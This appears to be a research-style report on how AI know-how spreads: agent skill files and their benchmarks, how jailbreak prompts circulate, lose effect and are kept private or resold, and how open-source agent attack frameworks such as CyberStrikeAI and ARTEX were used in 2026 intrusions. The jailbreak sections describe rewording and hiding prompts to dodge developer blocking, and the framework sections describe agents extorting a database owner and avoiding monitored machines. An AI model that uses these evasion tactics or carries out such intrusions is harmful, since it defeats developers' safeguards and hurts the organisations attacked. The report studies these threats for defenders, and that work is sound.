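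The 16.6-point average also overstates what skill files do in general. Reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. The skills came from the best quarter of those available, with an average quality score of 10.1 out of 12, against 6.2 for skills in circulation. No test compared the skills with an equal amount of irrelevant text, so part of the gain could come from having more text, though irrelevant text seems unlikely to teach an agent the right flood distribution.

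More instructions did not mean better results. Tasks with one to three skills gained 18 or 19 points, while those with four or more gained about 10. The five tasks with the longest documentation gained almost nothing. On 13 of the 87 tasks, the skills lowered the pass rate, for instance by leading the agent to follow a complicated procedure when a simpler one would have worked.

The benefit also varied by model and harness. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the weakest model, gained only 4.1 points and opened the skills in fewer than half of its runs. Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in Claude Code but 11.1 in OpenHands, an open-source harness. Kimi K2.6, a mid-ranked Chinese open-weight model, gained enough from the skills to score 54.0% in OpenHands, slightly above the 51.5% GPT-5.5 scored there without them. With the same skills, GPT-5.5 scored 67.3%, so Kimi K2.6 still trailed when both models had them.

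### Why self-written skills failed

The logs suggest that much of the loss in the table had causes other than the quality of the skills, so the table doesn't prove that agents can follow a good procedure but can't write one. In 10 of 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs that Li and colleagues examined, the agent never opened or mentioned the skills, so their content can't have affected the result. In Claude Code, the agent wrote the skills and worked on the task in a single run, and on one task the writing used up the run before the agent had produced anything to grade.

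Some self-written skills contained confident mistakes. In a task that involved calculating the mass of a scanned object, an agent wrote that the measurements were in millimetres and included a script that converted them. In both later attempts, agents ran the script without questioning it and got a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. Even this is not a clear-cut mistake, since the graders later changed the test to accept the millimetre interpretation as well.

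The writer was also at a disadvantage because it was told not to solve the task directly. It had to write down a procedure without having carried it out, which few people could do reliably.

### Skills that agents improve by trial and error

*Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) describes an agent that tests and revises skill files. This optimiser starts with a generic file that identifies the task but gives no useful advice. A second agent attempts training tasks with that file. The optimiser reads the logs, works out what went wrong, writes one or two revised versions and scores them. A separate reviewer rejects revisions that make no substantive change or that the second agent never loads. The cycle produces up to four revisions per skill.

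The optimiser and the working agent use the same model, so the expertise does not come from a stronger model. The optimiser's own procedure is also a skill file, which it had already improved by the same method. Without that earlier improvement, the final score was 4.8 points lower.

The test used 83 SkillsBench tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna running in Codex. The agent passed 45.5% without a skill, 56.4% with human-curated skills and 60.7% with optimised ones. Without a skill it failed 54.5% of the time, so the shares of failures removed are:

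- human-curated skills: (56.4 − 45.5)/54.5, or 20%
- optimised skills: (60.7 − 45.5)/54.5, or 28%

Skills that the agent wrote without this cycle of testing and revision took it down to 42.9%, which added about 5% to its failures.

The 4.3-point lead over human-curated skills amounts to fewer than four tasks out of 83. But optimised skills also led by 5.3 points with the older GPT-5.6 Luna, and by 3.6 points when GPT-6 Luna ran in a different harness. These comparisons all use the same tasks, so they are weak evidence of how the method would do on other work.

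The result shows that a person does not have to write the procedure, contrary to the strong version of the claim that agents depend on human know-how. The model did worse with skills it had written in advance, but after testing and revising, it did better than with the human-curated ones.

People still supplied much of the knowledge, however. The optimiser could read the training tasks' tests and reference solutions. In one case, its first draft of a skill for exporting the parts of a 3D scene failed because it grouped the parts wrongly. The optimiser took the correct grouping rule from the supplied program that generates the right answers, wrote it into the skill file and added a script. The new skill passed all five test attempts. Automating this is useful, but it looks more like writing instructions from someone's existing solution than discovering the method from scratch.

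Tao and colleagues also limit their method to fields where software can reliably score the result. Optimised skills did best in mathematics, with 92% against 40% for human-curated skills, and in software engineering, with 65.7% against 47.1%. Human-curated skills did better in natural science (67.1% against 57.1%) and finance (37.8% against 26.7%). Each field has five to 14 tasks, so these differences are rough. Agents seem to need people more to define a correct result than to write instructions.

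Optimising one skill took an average of 66,000 output tokens and about 8.7 million input tokens, most of which were repeated text that the system had cached. Only one person has to do this, since everyone else can copy the finished file.

### Two million listings and few records

Li and colleagues counted 2,014,000 skill listings in a snapshot from spring 2026, about 1.77 million on marketplaces and 235,000 directly on GitHub and similar sources. They removed duplicates within each source but not between sources, so some skills are counted more than once. On the busiest day, April 7, people added more than 33,000. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports more than two million listings on a single marketplace, SkillsMP, after fourfold growth in six months.

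Much of this growth consists of copies. Zhu and colleagues compared 137,470 skills from SkillsMP. They compared metadata, prose and code separately because someone may rewrite one and leave the others alone. Exact duplicates made up 14.6% of the collection, and 66.8% of the skills closely resembled at least one other. In 95.3% of the matching pairs, the skills had different authors. Among related skills with the same name, 97% of pairs differed in some way.

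Three harmless cases show how the copying works. One GitHub user's copy of Anthropic's skill for Word documents matches the original in all 20,056 characters. Another user added one line, a category label, to a skill for making animated GIFs. A third left the workflow of a spreadsheet skill unchanged but added about 2,700 characters, including an instruction to read another file from their own collection. Anyone who copies only the edited skill won't have that file.

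Similar skills are not necessarily copies, since two people can describe the same job in similar words. A broader estimate from the same data, that the 137,470 skills include only 56,043 distinct ones, is less reliable. It counts skills as the same if a chain of resemblances connects them, and one chain connects 61,651 skills. That is 45% of the collection, and it seems unlikely that they are all the same skill. This group accounts for about three quarters of the estimated redundancy.

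Skill files usually lack the version numbers and dependency lists that let users of ordinary software packages see that an update exists. Of the four marketplaces in *Inside the Skill Market* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), only ClawHub shows version information, and most of the software-engineering skills there never changed after their first release. If a skill's author corrects a mistake, people who copied the skill earlier won't hear about the correction. Zhu and colleagues found that 67% of skills that share a name with others had a fuller version elsewhere, often by a different author. They measured fullness by length, code and coverage, so the fuller version may not work better.

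Authors don't maintain the originals for long either, apparently adjusting a skill for a few days and then leaving it alone. Huang and colleagues followed 84,200 skills on GitHub through 750,898 recorded changes. After creation, 58.5% of the skills changed fewer than five times, and 83.1% of successive changes came within a week of each other. The typical skill probably gets even less attention, because the sample excluded skills with three or fewer recorded changes and repositories that hardly anyone had noticed.

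### What keeps a copied skill from working elsewhere

Zhang and colleagues ran 31 automatic checks on 138,133 skill files from 20,556 repositories, and 91.8% of the files failed at least one. They warn against concluding that 92% of skills are broken. One of the most common faults, found in 44.3% of the files, is repeating the skill's name as a heading, which only wastes a few tokens. Other faults matter more when the author shares the file.

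An agent may never load a skill if the description doesn't explain when to use it. Zhang and colleagues found this fault in 52.3% of descriptions. Huang and colleagues, using a different method and a better-maintained sample, found it in 28.9%. Faulty descriptions seem to make skills only modestly harder to find. In a test with 20,000 skills, a keyword search ranked the right one first 88.5% of the time when its description was sound and 82.6% when it was faulty. Actual harnesses let the model choose, which may narrow the gap. But Zhang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which the benefit of having skills became unreliable when agents had to find what they needed among 34,000 real ones.

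A skill can also depend on its author's set-up. About 6% of the files name a particular AI model, a platform's folders or a command that exists on only one operating system. These faults are nearly three times as common in files with a mark of AI generation. Zhang and colleagues suspect that many people solve a problem in conversation with an AI, save the result as a skill and leave in the details of that one job, but they didn't test this.

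Only 35.2% of the skills that Huang and colleagues studied include steps for verifying the result, and about half include instructions for handling failures. Missing checks are a bigger problem for someone who downloaded a skill because they don't know the job, since they probably won't notice a bad result that an author who knows the job would often catch.

Even a well-written skill may not be useful in another repository. Zhang and colleagues read 419 faultless skills from popular repositories and found that they consistently contained knowledge about a particular project, framework or service, rather than general advice that a model could produce. That knowledge makes the skills worth having but limits where they can be used. Huang and colleagues found that the most frequently edited skills tend to be complex, project-specific ones that need updating whenever the project changes. A copy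 in another repository misses those updates. The flood-risk skill is easier to reuse because its method is a public standard that works on any river.

According to Cao and colleagues, marketplace ratings cover safety, clarity and completeness but don't measure whether a skill works in a new setting. A skill picked at random from a marketplace therefore probably adds much less than 16.6 points and may add nothing.

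### What the cybersecurity results imply

On SkillsBench's seven cybersecurity tasks, human-curated skills raised the average pass rate from 29.5% to 48.4%, a larger gain than in most fields. Well over half of the increase came from a single intrusion-detection task, which went from 0% to 81.5%. Agents did slightly worse with skills on two other tasks, apparently because the skills pointed them to methods they couldn't debug. Li and colleagues advise treating results from so few tasks as descriptive.

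In the *Skill∞* experiment, GPT-6 Luna passed 51.4% of its attempts at the cybersecurity tasks without a skill, 51.4% with optimised skills and 68.6% with human-curated ones. With seven tasks and five attempts at each, the gap between the two kinds of skill is six passes out of 35, which is weak evidence that security know-how still has to come from people. When the same model ran in the other harness, optimised skills did slightly better than human-curated ones, 68.6% to 65.7%.

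These results show that a written procedure can let an agent complete a limited security job it would otherwise fail, even if someone other than the agent's user wrote the procedure. This mechanism is not specific to defence, so a good procedure for an offensive job would probably help in the same way.

The two benchmarks don't show that skill files let an unskilled person break into a network. The security tasks that Li and colleagues discuss are defensive, such as detecting intrusions and repairing a known flaw. The agents worked in sealed-off environments, with a stated goal and a script to check the result. A real intruder has to choose a target, avoid detection and decide what to do when the network doesn't match the instructions. No human users took part, so neither benchmark tests whether a novice and an expert would do equally well with the same good skill file.

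Security-testing procedures circulate alongside the spreadsheet and GIF skills. They are distinct from malicious skills, which attack whoever installs them. Zhu and colleagues searched their 137,470 skills for code associated with common security weaknesses, such as inputs for testing whether a website is vulnerable, and found it in 938, or about 0.7%. Some of these just contained careless code, such as a password left in the text. The 938 skills had 16,587 links to similar skills, but only 16% of those links led to a skill with the same kind of code. Counting all the similar skills would therefore greatly exaggerate how far the security-related code has spread.

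## How jailbreak prompts travel between online communities

Developers of hosted models try to block jailbreaks, unlike skill files, so people who share jailbreaks have to keep rewording them or hide the ones that still work. Researchers have tracked public jailbreak sharing since late 2022. Most of what they have found is amateur and short-lived, and publicly shared prompts have had low success rates in recent tests on leading models.

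### The 2023 baseline

The most detailed record of how jailbreaks spread covers December 2022 to December 2023, roughly ChatGPT's first year. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers (group chats), three prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. They identified 1,405 of the prompts (9.3%) as jailbreaks, relying mainly on users' own tags and then reviewing the results by hand.

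Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak prompt, 632 did so only once. But 28 accounts shared them over more than 100 days, averaging nine each. If few of those prompts overlapped, these 28 accounts, 3.5% of the total, supplied about 18% of the jailbreaks. The busiest account posted 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days, first targeting GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4 and Google's Bard as those models appeared.

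To find variants of the same prompt, Shen and colleagues counted how many single-character changes would turn one prompt into another. They linked pairs that were similar enough and used a standard algorithm to sort the linked prompts into 131 clusters. About nine in ten clusters contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small clusters lasted 42 days and involved two accounts and two sources, while the larger ones lasted 208 days and involved 24 accounts and seven sources.

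Shen and colleagues suggest that people copy and adapt effective prompts, and that ineffective ones soon disappear. Their tests support this only weakly. On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, prompts from the large clusters succeeded 68.5% of the time, compared with 64.4% for a sample from the small clusters. Large clusters also tend to cover longer periods simply because they contain more dated posts.

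### From first post to prompt-sharing site

Jailbreaks usually started on Reddit or Discord and spread from there. The first prompt in the most widely copied cluster appeared on a Reddit forum on January 8, 2023. Variants first appeared in other Reddit forums and on Discord about a month later. Jailbreaks tended to reach websites last, on average 23 days after a cluster first appeared on Reddit or Discord. The most widely copied cluster stopped spreading after October 2023, possibly because developers had blocked it.

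Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied between 62% and 100% of each month's jailbreaks. From September, websites supplied more than 75%. Users of sites such as FlowGPT had begun to publish ready-made chatbots that combined a model with a jailbreak, so the next user did not have to copy the prompt. Reddit and Discord became places to advertise these chatbots.

Part of this migration may reflect what people tagged as a jailbreak. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the published collection, which lists more jailbreaks than the original paper analyses. Of 2,674 distinct entries, only about a third were general-purpose jailbreaks, meaning prompts that a user can combine with any harmful request. Another 1,036 were single-purpose role-play scenarios, often long stories meant to produce sexual content, and all of them came from FlowGPT. A rise in such stories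 on that one website would look like jailbreaks moving to websites in general.

Clusters that began on Discord took longer to reach other platforms. One took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. In the Discord comments, Shen and colleagues found people explicitly asking others not to share the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. The 23-day average therefore includes prompts that people were trying to keep quiet as well as those they were promoting.

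### What happened when OpenAI responded

Shen and colleagues also tested whether the prompts kept working. They combined five prompts from each of the 11 largest clusters with 390 questions in areas that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, and ran them on three dated versions of GPT-3.5. They added a sample of 129 prompts from the smaller clusters. The table shows how often the model answered the question.

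| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Large clusters, average | Large clusters, best prompt | Small clusters, average | Small clusters, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

The same prompts worked almost as well in June as in March, but most of them failed in November, which shows that a shared prompt can suddenly lose its effect. OpenAI replaced all three versions long ago, so these rates don't measure how well jailbreaks work on today's models.

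By that point, adding a typical jailbreak made the model less likely to answer. The November version answered 41.6% of the questions when the researchers asked directly, and 10.3% when they added a popular jailbreak. The direct rate was high because the questions included topics such as political campaigning and legal advice, which the model often discussed anyway. The model refused even a simple sum when some of the failed jailbreaks were placed before it. OpenAI had probably taught the system to recognise the jailbreak prompts themselves, whatever the user was asking for.

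That kind of defence gives people a reason to produce variants, and reworded copies did regain some of the lost success. It also favours obscure prompts. Three prompts from the small clusters, two from Discord and one from FlowGPT, still worked more than 80% of the time in November. Three prompts are few, but they fit the idea that a developer is slower to block prompts that fewer people have seen.

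Most users don't seem to have responded with more elaborate attempts. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) covers 2.2 million chatbot conversations, most from ordinary use and some from hacking events. Attempts to get harmful replies were hardly more complex than normal chat by a dozen measures, such as vocabulary and predictability. In the one dataset that covered a period long enough to show trends, the toxicity and complexity of users' messages stayed about the same. The chatbots' replies became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way, which Creo and colleagues attribute to model updates.

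This is limited evidence about jailbreaks because Creo and colleagues counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if software scored both the user's message and the reply as toxic. This measure catches insults and sexual content but can miss a polite request for something dangerous. The drop in June also doesn't match Shen and colleagues' tests, in which jailbreaks worked about as well on the June version of GPT-3.5 as on the March one. The update may have made the model less likely to join in abusive chat but had little effect on the shared jailbreaks.

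A developer can block a particular prompt only after learning about it. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, outsiders often have no way to report a jailbreak to the company. Public posts are therefore probably one of the main ways developers find out, so the requests for secrecy on Discord make sense.

### How users choose among shared prompts

Piet and colleagues wanted to know how quickly a filter that detects jailbreaks goes out of date. They needed a daily record of the jailbreaks people were using, which only the companies that run the models have. As a substitute, they used 188 archived copies from 2023 of JailbreakChat, a website where users voted prompts up or down.

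Their model has two types of user. Novices want something that works and tend to come across whatever is well known, so they choose each prompt with a probability proportional to its net votes (upvotes minus downvotes). Experienced users follow the latest discussions, so they choose in proportion to how fast a prompt's net votes are growing. If prompt *i* has *v*ᵢ net votes and gains *g*ᵢ a day, the probabilities are:

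- novice: *v*ᵢ divided by the sum of all the *v*'s
- experienced user: *g*ᵢ divided by the sum of all the *g*'s

Negative values count as zero. Suppose the site lists three prompts with 600, 300 and 100 net votes, which are gaining 2, 3 and 15 votes a day. A novice picks the first with probability 600/1,000, or 60%. An experienced user picks the third with probability 15/20, or 75%.

| Prompt | Net votes | Votes gained per day | Novice's choice | Experienced user's choice | Equal mix of both |
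|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 2 | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| B | 300 | 3 | 30% | 15% | 22.5% |
| C | 100 | 15 | 10% | 75% | 42.5% |

The last column is included because Piet and colleagues drew ten prompts for each day, each equally likely to follow either rule. With that mix, prompt C is already the most used, although it has a sixth of A's votes. If each prompt kept gaining votes at its current daily rate, C would need 39 days to overtake A's total. Until then, novices would keep preferring A, even if the developer had already blocked it.

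Both rules for how users choose are assumptions, not observed behavior, and so is the even split between novices and experienced users. Votes are also an imperfect guide to what works now, since someone who liked a prompt has little reason to return months later and withdraw the vote after it stops working.

With this dataset, a detector trained on the first month of jailbreaks missed 0.2% of them at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining the detector every week on its own classifications largely solved the problem. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the retrained detector missed 0.3% of jailbreaks, compared with about 4% for the one that was never retrained. Piet and colleagues conclude that general-purpose jailbreaks evolve slowly enough for a filter to keep up.

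That conclusion depends partly on how the dataset simulates users. About 3,000 of its roughly 3,900 jailbreaks are simulated choices among only 76 prompts. The simulation sends half the users to long-standing favourites, which makes slow change almost automatic. Real users might abandon a blocked prompt much faster. Piet and colleagues also expect this kind of retraining to fail if a completely new type of jailbreak suddenly appears, and they designed a separate monitoring method for that case.

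### Why visibility is a poor measure of danger

*PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) covers a later period, January to May 2025. Its software searched Reddit, Discord, GitHub, Twitter and security forums, and the final dataset had 198 distinct prompts. The software first found 42.9% of them on Discord, 31.3% on Reddit, 18.2% on GitHub and the rest on the forums, but a prompt may have been posted elsewhere first. The data are a single snapshot, so they can't show prompts moving between platforms.

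The team tried the prompts on nine commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and altered each prompt in 71 ways. The models gave a harmful answer in 2.0% of the tests. Prompts from Discord drew harmful answers in 2.8% of tests, and those from GitHub in 1.3%. By model, the rate ranged from 0.6% for GPT-4.5 to 4.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet. The alterations may have broken some prompts that worked as posted. The paper also gives success rates of 11% and 17% for two categories of risk, which are hard to reconcile with an average of 2%, so the figures are best read as rough.

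Discord's large share of sightings depends on which servers and forums the software monitored, so it doesn't show that Discord is the most dangerous platform. Popularity within a platform is not a much better guide to danger. People share a prompt because it is new or funny, or because it worked once on the model they were using, and the developer has had the best chance to block the most visible prompts. Gasmi and colleagues gave community engagement a third of the weight in their risk score and the rest to potential harm and sophistication. The score correlated only modestly with success (0.32), and no prompt scored above 47 out of 100. Gasmi and colleagues suspect that the more serious jailbreaks stay in private research or criminal forums.

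A low average success rate can also hide a few very effective prompts. A 2% average could mean that every prompt works one time in fifty, or that one prompt in fifty works every time. The second case is much more worrying, because people can find the prompt that works and pass it on. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) suggests that success is uneven. Of 3,212 prompts, 151 (4.7%) worked at least nine times in ten on all twelve models tested.

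Many other prompts worked on some models and not others. Even between two models with identical training, about 11% of prompts worked reliably on one but not the other. A user who praises a prompt and a user who calls it broken may both be right, so a third user can't learn much from their combined votes.

### Packaging and resale

Some people would rather pay than search for a working prompt. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024, a different team from the one behind ARTEMIS) studied 212 malicious applications built on language models, mostly from 2023. Only 14 were paid services advertised on underground markets, so the usual description of the whole group as underground services is a little misleading. The other 198 were chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two public sites where anyone can combine a model with a prompt.

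The applications whose inner workings the team could identify used only eight models, and GPT-3.5 powered 174 of the 198 public chatbots. The team also recovered 182 jailbreak prompts, which shared many themes with jailbreaks already circulating in public. The prompt behind one paid service closely resembled a publicly available free one, and free prompts could produce output very similar to that of the paid services, so in such cases customers were paying for convenience. Other sellers needed no jailbreak because they had renamed a model with little or no refusal training.

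Price was a poor guide to quality, as a service that charged $120 a month performed worse than one that cost $10. The best-known service, WormGPT, took in $28,325 in under two months, but Lin and colleagues paid for it and never received access, and other buyers made the same complaint. Its income is therefore evidence that people wanted such a product, but not of how many got to use one. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a Cambridge study of crime forums, likewise found much interest in these services but little discussion of active use.

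Four of the nine paid services the team obtained were still running in March 2024. Of the other five, three had stopped because OpenAI retired the models they relied on, and two because their websites closed. None of the five seems to have ended because a jailbreak stopped working. Most of the public chatbots stayed online even after the team reported them to the sites, with 87 of 125 still available on Poe and 63 of 73 on FlowGPT. These figures don't show how many still worked, since a chatbot can stay online long after its jailbreak has failed.

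The trade was still going in August 2026, when Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* described Kriminal, a subscription chatbot for criminals that appears in Google's search results and lists five price levels on a public page. Researchers at the security company ThreatDown found that Kriminal was reselling jailbroken access to xAI's model Grok. Like most of the applications from 2023, it depends on someone else's hosted model.

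### The picture in 2026

Recent accounts of where jailbreaks circulate come mostly from companies that sell threat intelligence. These companies monitor places that academics rarely reach, but they have a commercial interest in describing a growing threat. Their public summaries contain more examples than measurements.

Ryan Aliapoulios, a researcher at Open Measures, one of these companies, says in IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* that people discover jailbreaks on 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on Telegram. He says people also use X for promotion and to link to the other platforms, but calls this more a subjective interpretation than a finding from data. The use of Discord for development fits the 2023 evidence, while the separate sales channel suggests a more commercial system than the one Shen and colleagues saw.

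Stevens, in *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, reports activity from July 2025 to July 2026 on forums, GitHub, Telegram and marketplaces, and in direct messages. Some prompts from 2023 were still circulating, including one that a forum user had been advertising since that year. People can evidently keep sharing a prompt after the models it was written for are retired, whether or not it still works. Stevens also describes a shift from single prompts to repeatable procedures that try several models. If that is right, counting prompts will capture less and less of what people share.

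People now start talking about jailbreaks almost as soon as a model comes out. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and a dark-web forum user was posting about it the next day, according to the *Flash Report* from ZeroFox, a threat-intelligence company. ZeroFox also saw Telegram users offering jailbreaks for other Claude models. It calls the jailbreaks "alleged", and the scams of 2023 are a good reason to be cautious about any such offer.

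The same collection of shared prompts can work well on one model and barely at all on another. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) tested 73 prompts from Reddit, Discord, GitHub and other sources on small open-weight models. The number that worked ranged from 49 on one of Google's Gemma models to one on a small DeepSeek model. Between 18 and 31 runs per model timed out, so the counts are approximate, but the gap is too wide for timeouts to explain.

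*JailMeter* (2026) reports that 11 published jailbreak methods, when retested on 12 Llama and GPT models, generally succeeded less often on the newer models. Some small models resisted better than large ones, but only because they couldn't follow the more complicated prompts. A more capable model can therefore be easier to jailbreak with a complicated prompt unless its developer also improves the safeguards.

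People can also avoid the need for jailbreaks by sharing models that don't refuse. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 1,643 GitHub repositories that share applications built on such models. Chatbots make up 37% of them and cybersecurity tools 16%. In 110 repositories, the code connects to Telegram, where someone with no technical knowledge can use the model by sending it a message. These applications resemble the packaged chatbots of 2023, except that no developer can break them by updating a hosted model.

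None of these three papers tracks individual prompts from one community to another, so Shen and colleagues' figures for lifespan and delay remain the most detailed, even though they cover only the first year of sharing.

### What private channels hide

All these studies sampled communities that researchers could access. Shen and colleagues found their Discord servers through a public directory and chose from the 20 largest. Gasmi and colleagues covered only public forums in English. A small, invitation-only group that shares prompts would appear in neither study unless a member leaked something.

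Unobserved sharing affects the dates as well as the totals. Shen and colleagues had access to the Discord server, so they could see that one cluster of prompts spent 142 days there before it reached Reddit. Someone watching only Reddit would have taken it for a new jailbreak. Other prompts in the data probably have similar hidden histories and longer lifespans than those measured, and prompts that never leaked are missing from the data.

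Private sales are also hard to sample. One seller became suspicious when Lin and colleagues asked how well a product worked, and refused to deal with them. The nine services they obtained may therefore come from less careful sellers, or from sellers with less to hide.

The hidden prompts are probably better on average than the public ones, because someone with a reliable jailbreak has a reason not to show it to the developer. Expert testing at least shows that effective jailbreaks exist. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute has jailbroken every leading model it has tested. This result isn't comparable with PrompTrend's 2% success rate, because the institute's experts could keep adapting their approach to one model. Davies also reports that, for some models, the time needed to find a jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to seven hours within six months.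 As good jailbreaks take longer to find, the people who find them have more reason to keep them private or charge for them.

A private jailbreak doesn't necessarily work, however. A seller can falsely claim to have one because buyers can't check, and several of the services from 2023 seem to have been frauds. The evidence can't show how much of the private trade consists of effective prompts.

The developer of a hosted model is in the best position to track how jailbreaks spread, because every jailbreak used on the model passes through the developer's servers, including those that people share only in private. Piet and colleagues say that this traffic would be the most accurate test of a jailbreak detector, but that privacy restrictions make it unavailable. When people run an open-weight model on their own computers, the developer has no record of their prompts.

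## Open-source attack frameworks and the intrusions that used them

An attack framework is a harness that runs security tools under a model's direction, for penetration testing or intrusion. Several of the best-known frameworks began as free tools for penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses before criminals do. During 2026, intruders used the same tools against financial institutions, schools and government agencies. The frameworks' contribution to the intruders' success is hard to separate from that of better models or badly defended victims.

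### What a new user inherits

Someone with only a list of good prompts still has to run each step by hand, notice when a step has failed and think of another. A framework automates all of this, so a new user starts with a working process.

Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) describes how ARTEX works, a framework that turned up in many of the year's incidents (it is separate from ARTEMIS, the research harness tested on a university network). The operator gives it a target and an objective. A planner agent breaks the objective into tasks, and worker agents carry them out with security tools. The software records machines, findings and progress in a shared graph, so a worker that starts late can build on what the others found. People who download ARTEX don't have to design this division of labour themselves.

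The connections to other software save even more effort. The developer of CyberStrikeAI, another framework, advertised links to more than 100 security tools, along with ready-made roles and a library of skills, according to Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage*. HexStrike AI connects to an agent the user already has, such as Claude Code. PentAGI has a web page where the operator can follow the attack.

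Frameworks also contain methods for recovering from errors. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* describes a case, documented by the security company Sysdig, in which a step failed while an agent was extorting a database owner. The agent found the cause and issued a corrected version within 31 seconds. A novice with a list of prompts might not have noticed the failure.

Users still have to supply a model, a target and money for tokens, and some apparently can't. Criminals are still learning how to run the free frameworks, according to Ian Gray of the intelligence company Flashpoint, cited in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026). On Russian-language forums, people ask for tutors and offer to work without pay to learn.

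### CyberStrikeAI, from release to withdrawal

A developer using the name Ed1s0nZ put the first version of CyberStrikeAI on GitHub on November 8, 2025. It carried a notice to run it only on systems the user owned or had permission to test. Team Cymru, a company that monitors internet traffic, saw little use at first. Between January 20 and February 26, 2026, it counted 21 internet addresses running the software, 16 of them in China, Singapore or Hong Kong.

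One of the other five was a server in Switzerland that Amazon's threat-intelligence team had already connected to an AI-assisted campaign against FortiGate network firewalls. Team Cymru's scans showed the server identifying itself as CyberStrikeAI, and its traffic records showed the server connecting to FortiGate devices. In March, The Hacker News (2026) reported that the attacker had used CyberStrikeAI to carry out the attacks. That inference is reasonable but goes slightly beyond the evidence, because traffic records don't show which program on a server opened a connection.

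The suspected attacker spoke Russian. If the attribution is right, a Chinese developer's tool reached someone in another language community within 12 weeks of its release.

Team Cymru also judged that the developer, Ed1s0nZ, has some ties to the Chinese government. It observed that Ed1s0nZ had shared CyberStrikeAI with a project run by Knownsec, a company that others have reported works for China's security ministry and army. The developer's profile also listed an award from the national vulnerability database, which the same ministry oversees, but the award later disappeared. The ties are an inference, since a Chinese security researcher with no government role might well show a new tool to a prominent company and receive an award for reporting vulnerabilities.

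The next detailed case came in November. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that Kaspersky, a Russian security company, described attacks on educational organisations in several African and Latin American countries. The intruders used CyberStrikeAI to expand their access after the first break-in, and went on to take full control of the victims' domains, the systems that manage an organisation's accounts and computers. The article doesn't attribute the break-in itself to the framework.

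ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, bought CyberStrikeAI towards the end of September 2026, about six months after the press had tied the framework to the FortiGate campaign. An archived copy of the project's page from October 10 shows more than 7,400 stars, which are roughly bookmarks, and more than 1,300 forks. A fork is a copy of a code repository kept under another account, and it may remain available after the original is removed. These counts measure interest rather than attacks, since many people star projects they never run, and many of those who do run this one are presumably security professionals.

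On November 26, two months after the purchase, ThreatBook discontinued the open-source version and removed it from GitHub. It said it did so because attackers worldwide were increasingly using tools such as CyberStrikeAI to strike at a speed and scale that had been unimaginable until recently. The company still offers a closed edition with more features, but only to businesses whose identity it has verified. Misuse was a real problem, but the withdrawal also removed a free competitor to ThreatBook's own product.

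Independent forks were still online on November 30, when The Hacker News reported the withdrawal. ThreatBook could only warn people that any copies they found might be unsafe or unreliable.

### ARTEX

ARTEX went through the same stages in about three months. A developer called Autumn-27 released it on GitHub in July 2026 for authorised testing. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), attackers were using it by August. The developer took the repository offline on October 8 after reports of abuse, but the software remained available through forks, archived copies, adapted versions and a commercial edition called ARTEX PRO.

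ARTEX had attracted between 1,500 and 2,000 stars in ten weeks, about a quarter of CyberStrikeAI's total, yet investigators have connected more of the known damage to ARTEX than to CyberStrikeAI. As with jailbreak prompts, a tool's popularity on a public site is a poor guide to how much harm it does.

In one of the worst cases the FBI lists, criminals took personal information on about 67,000 people in attacks on South Korean financial institutions. In another, intruders compromised customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service and from there could reach more than 2,250 other organisations' accounts. That number is high largely because one backup supplier has access to many clients' accounts. A human team with the same access could have reached just as many.

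The speed of the intrusions is easier to attribute to the framework. Some went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. ARTEX generates a lot of traffic that may set off alarms, but defenders have little time to act on them.

On October 29 the security company CrowdStrike published *ARTEX at Scale*, an account of a single operator (summarised by Trent, 2026). A group with links to China, which CrowdStrike calls VAPOR PANDA, directed agents against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. That figure counts the organisations the agents worked on, whether or not they broke in. The 11-day campaign began on October 17, nine days after the developer of ARTEX withdrew it.

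A person directed this campaign throughout. The agents shared what they learned, tried another route when blocked, and avoided computers running security-monitoring software. In one intrusion, planning alone used about 1.4 billion input tokens, some 3,300 times what Google's FlowAgent uses to repair a failing test. The price of the model matters a lot at that volume, which helps explain why, according to the FBI, attackers mostly run ARTEX on DeepSeek's inexpensive Flash models. The FBI also says these models rarely refuse the work.

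Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (October 30, 2026) advised defenders on countering what the company's security teams described as highly automated intrusions. In September, the same teams had written that the more advanced attackers were only beginning to move from simple prompting to agents.

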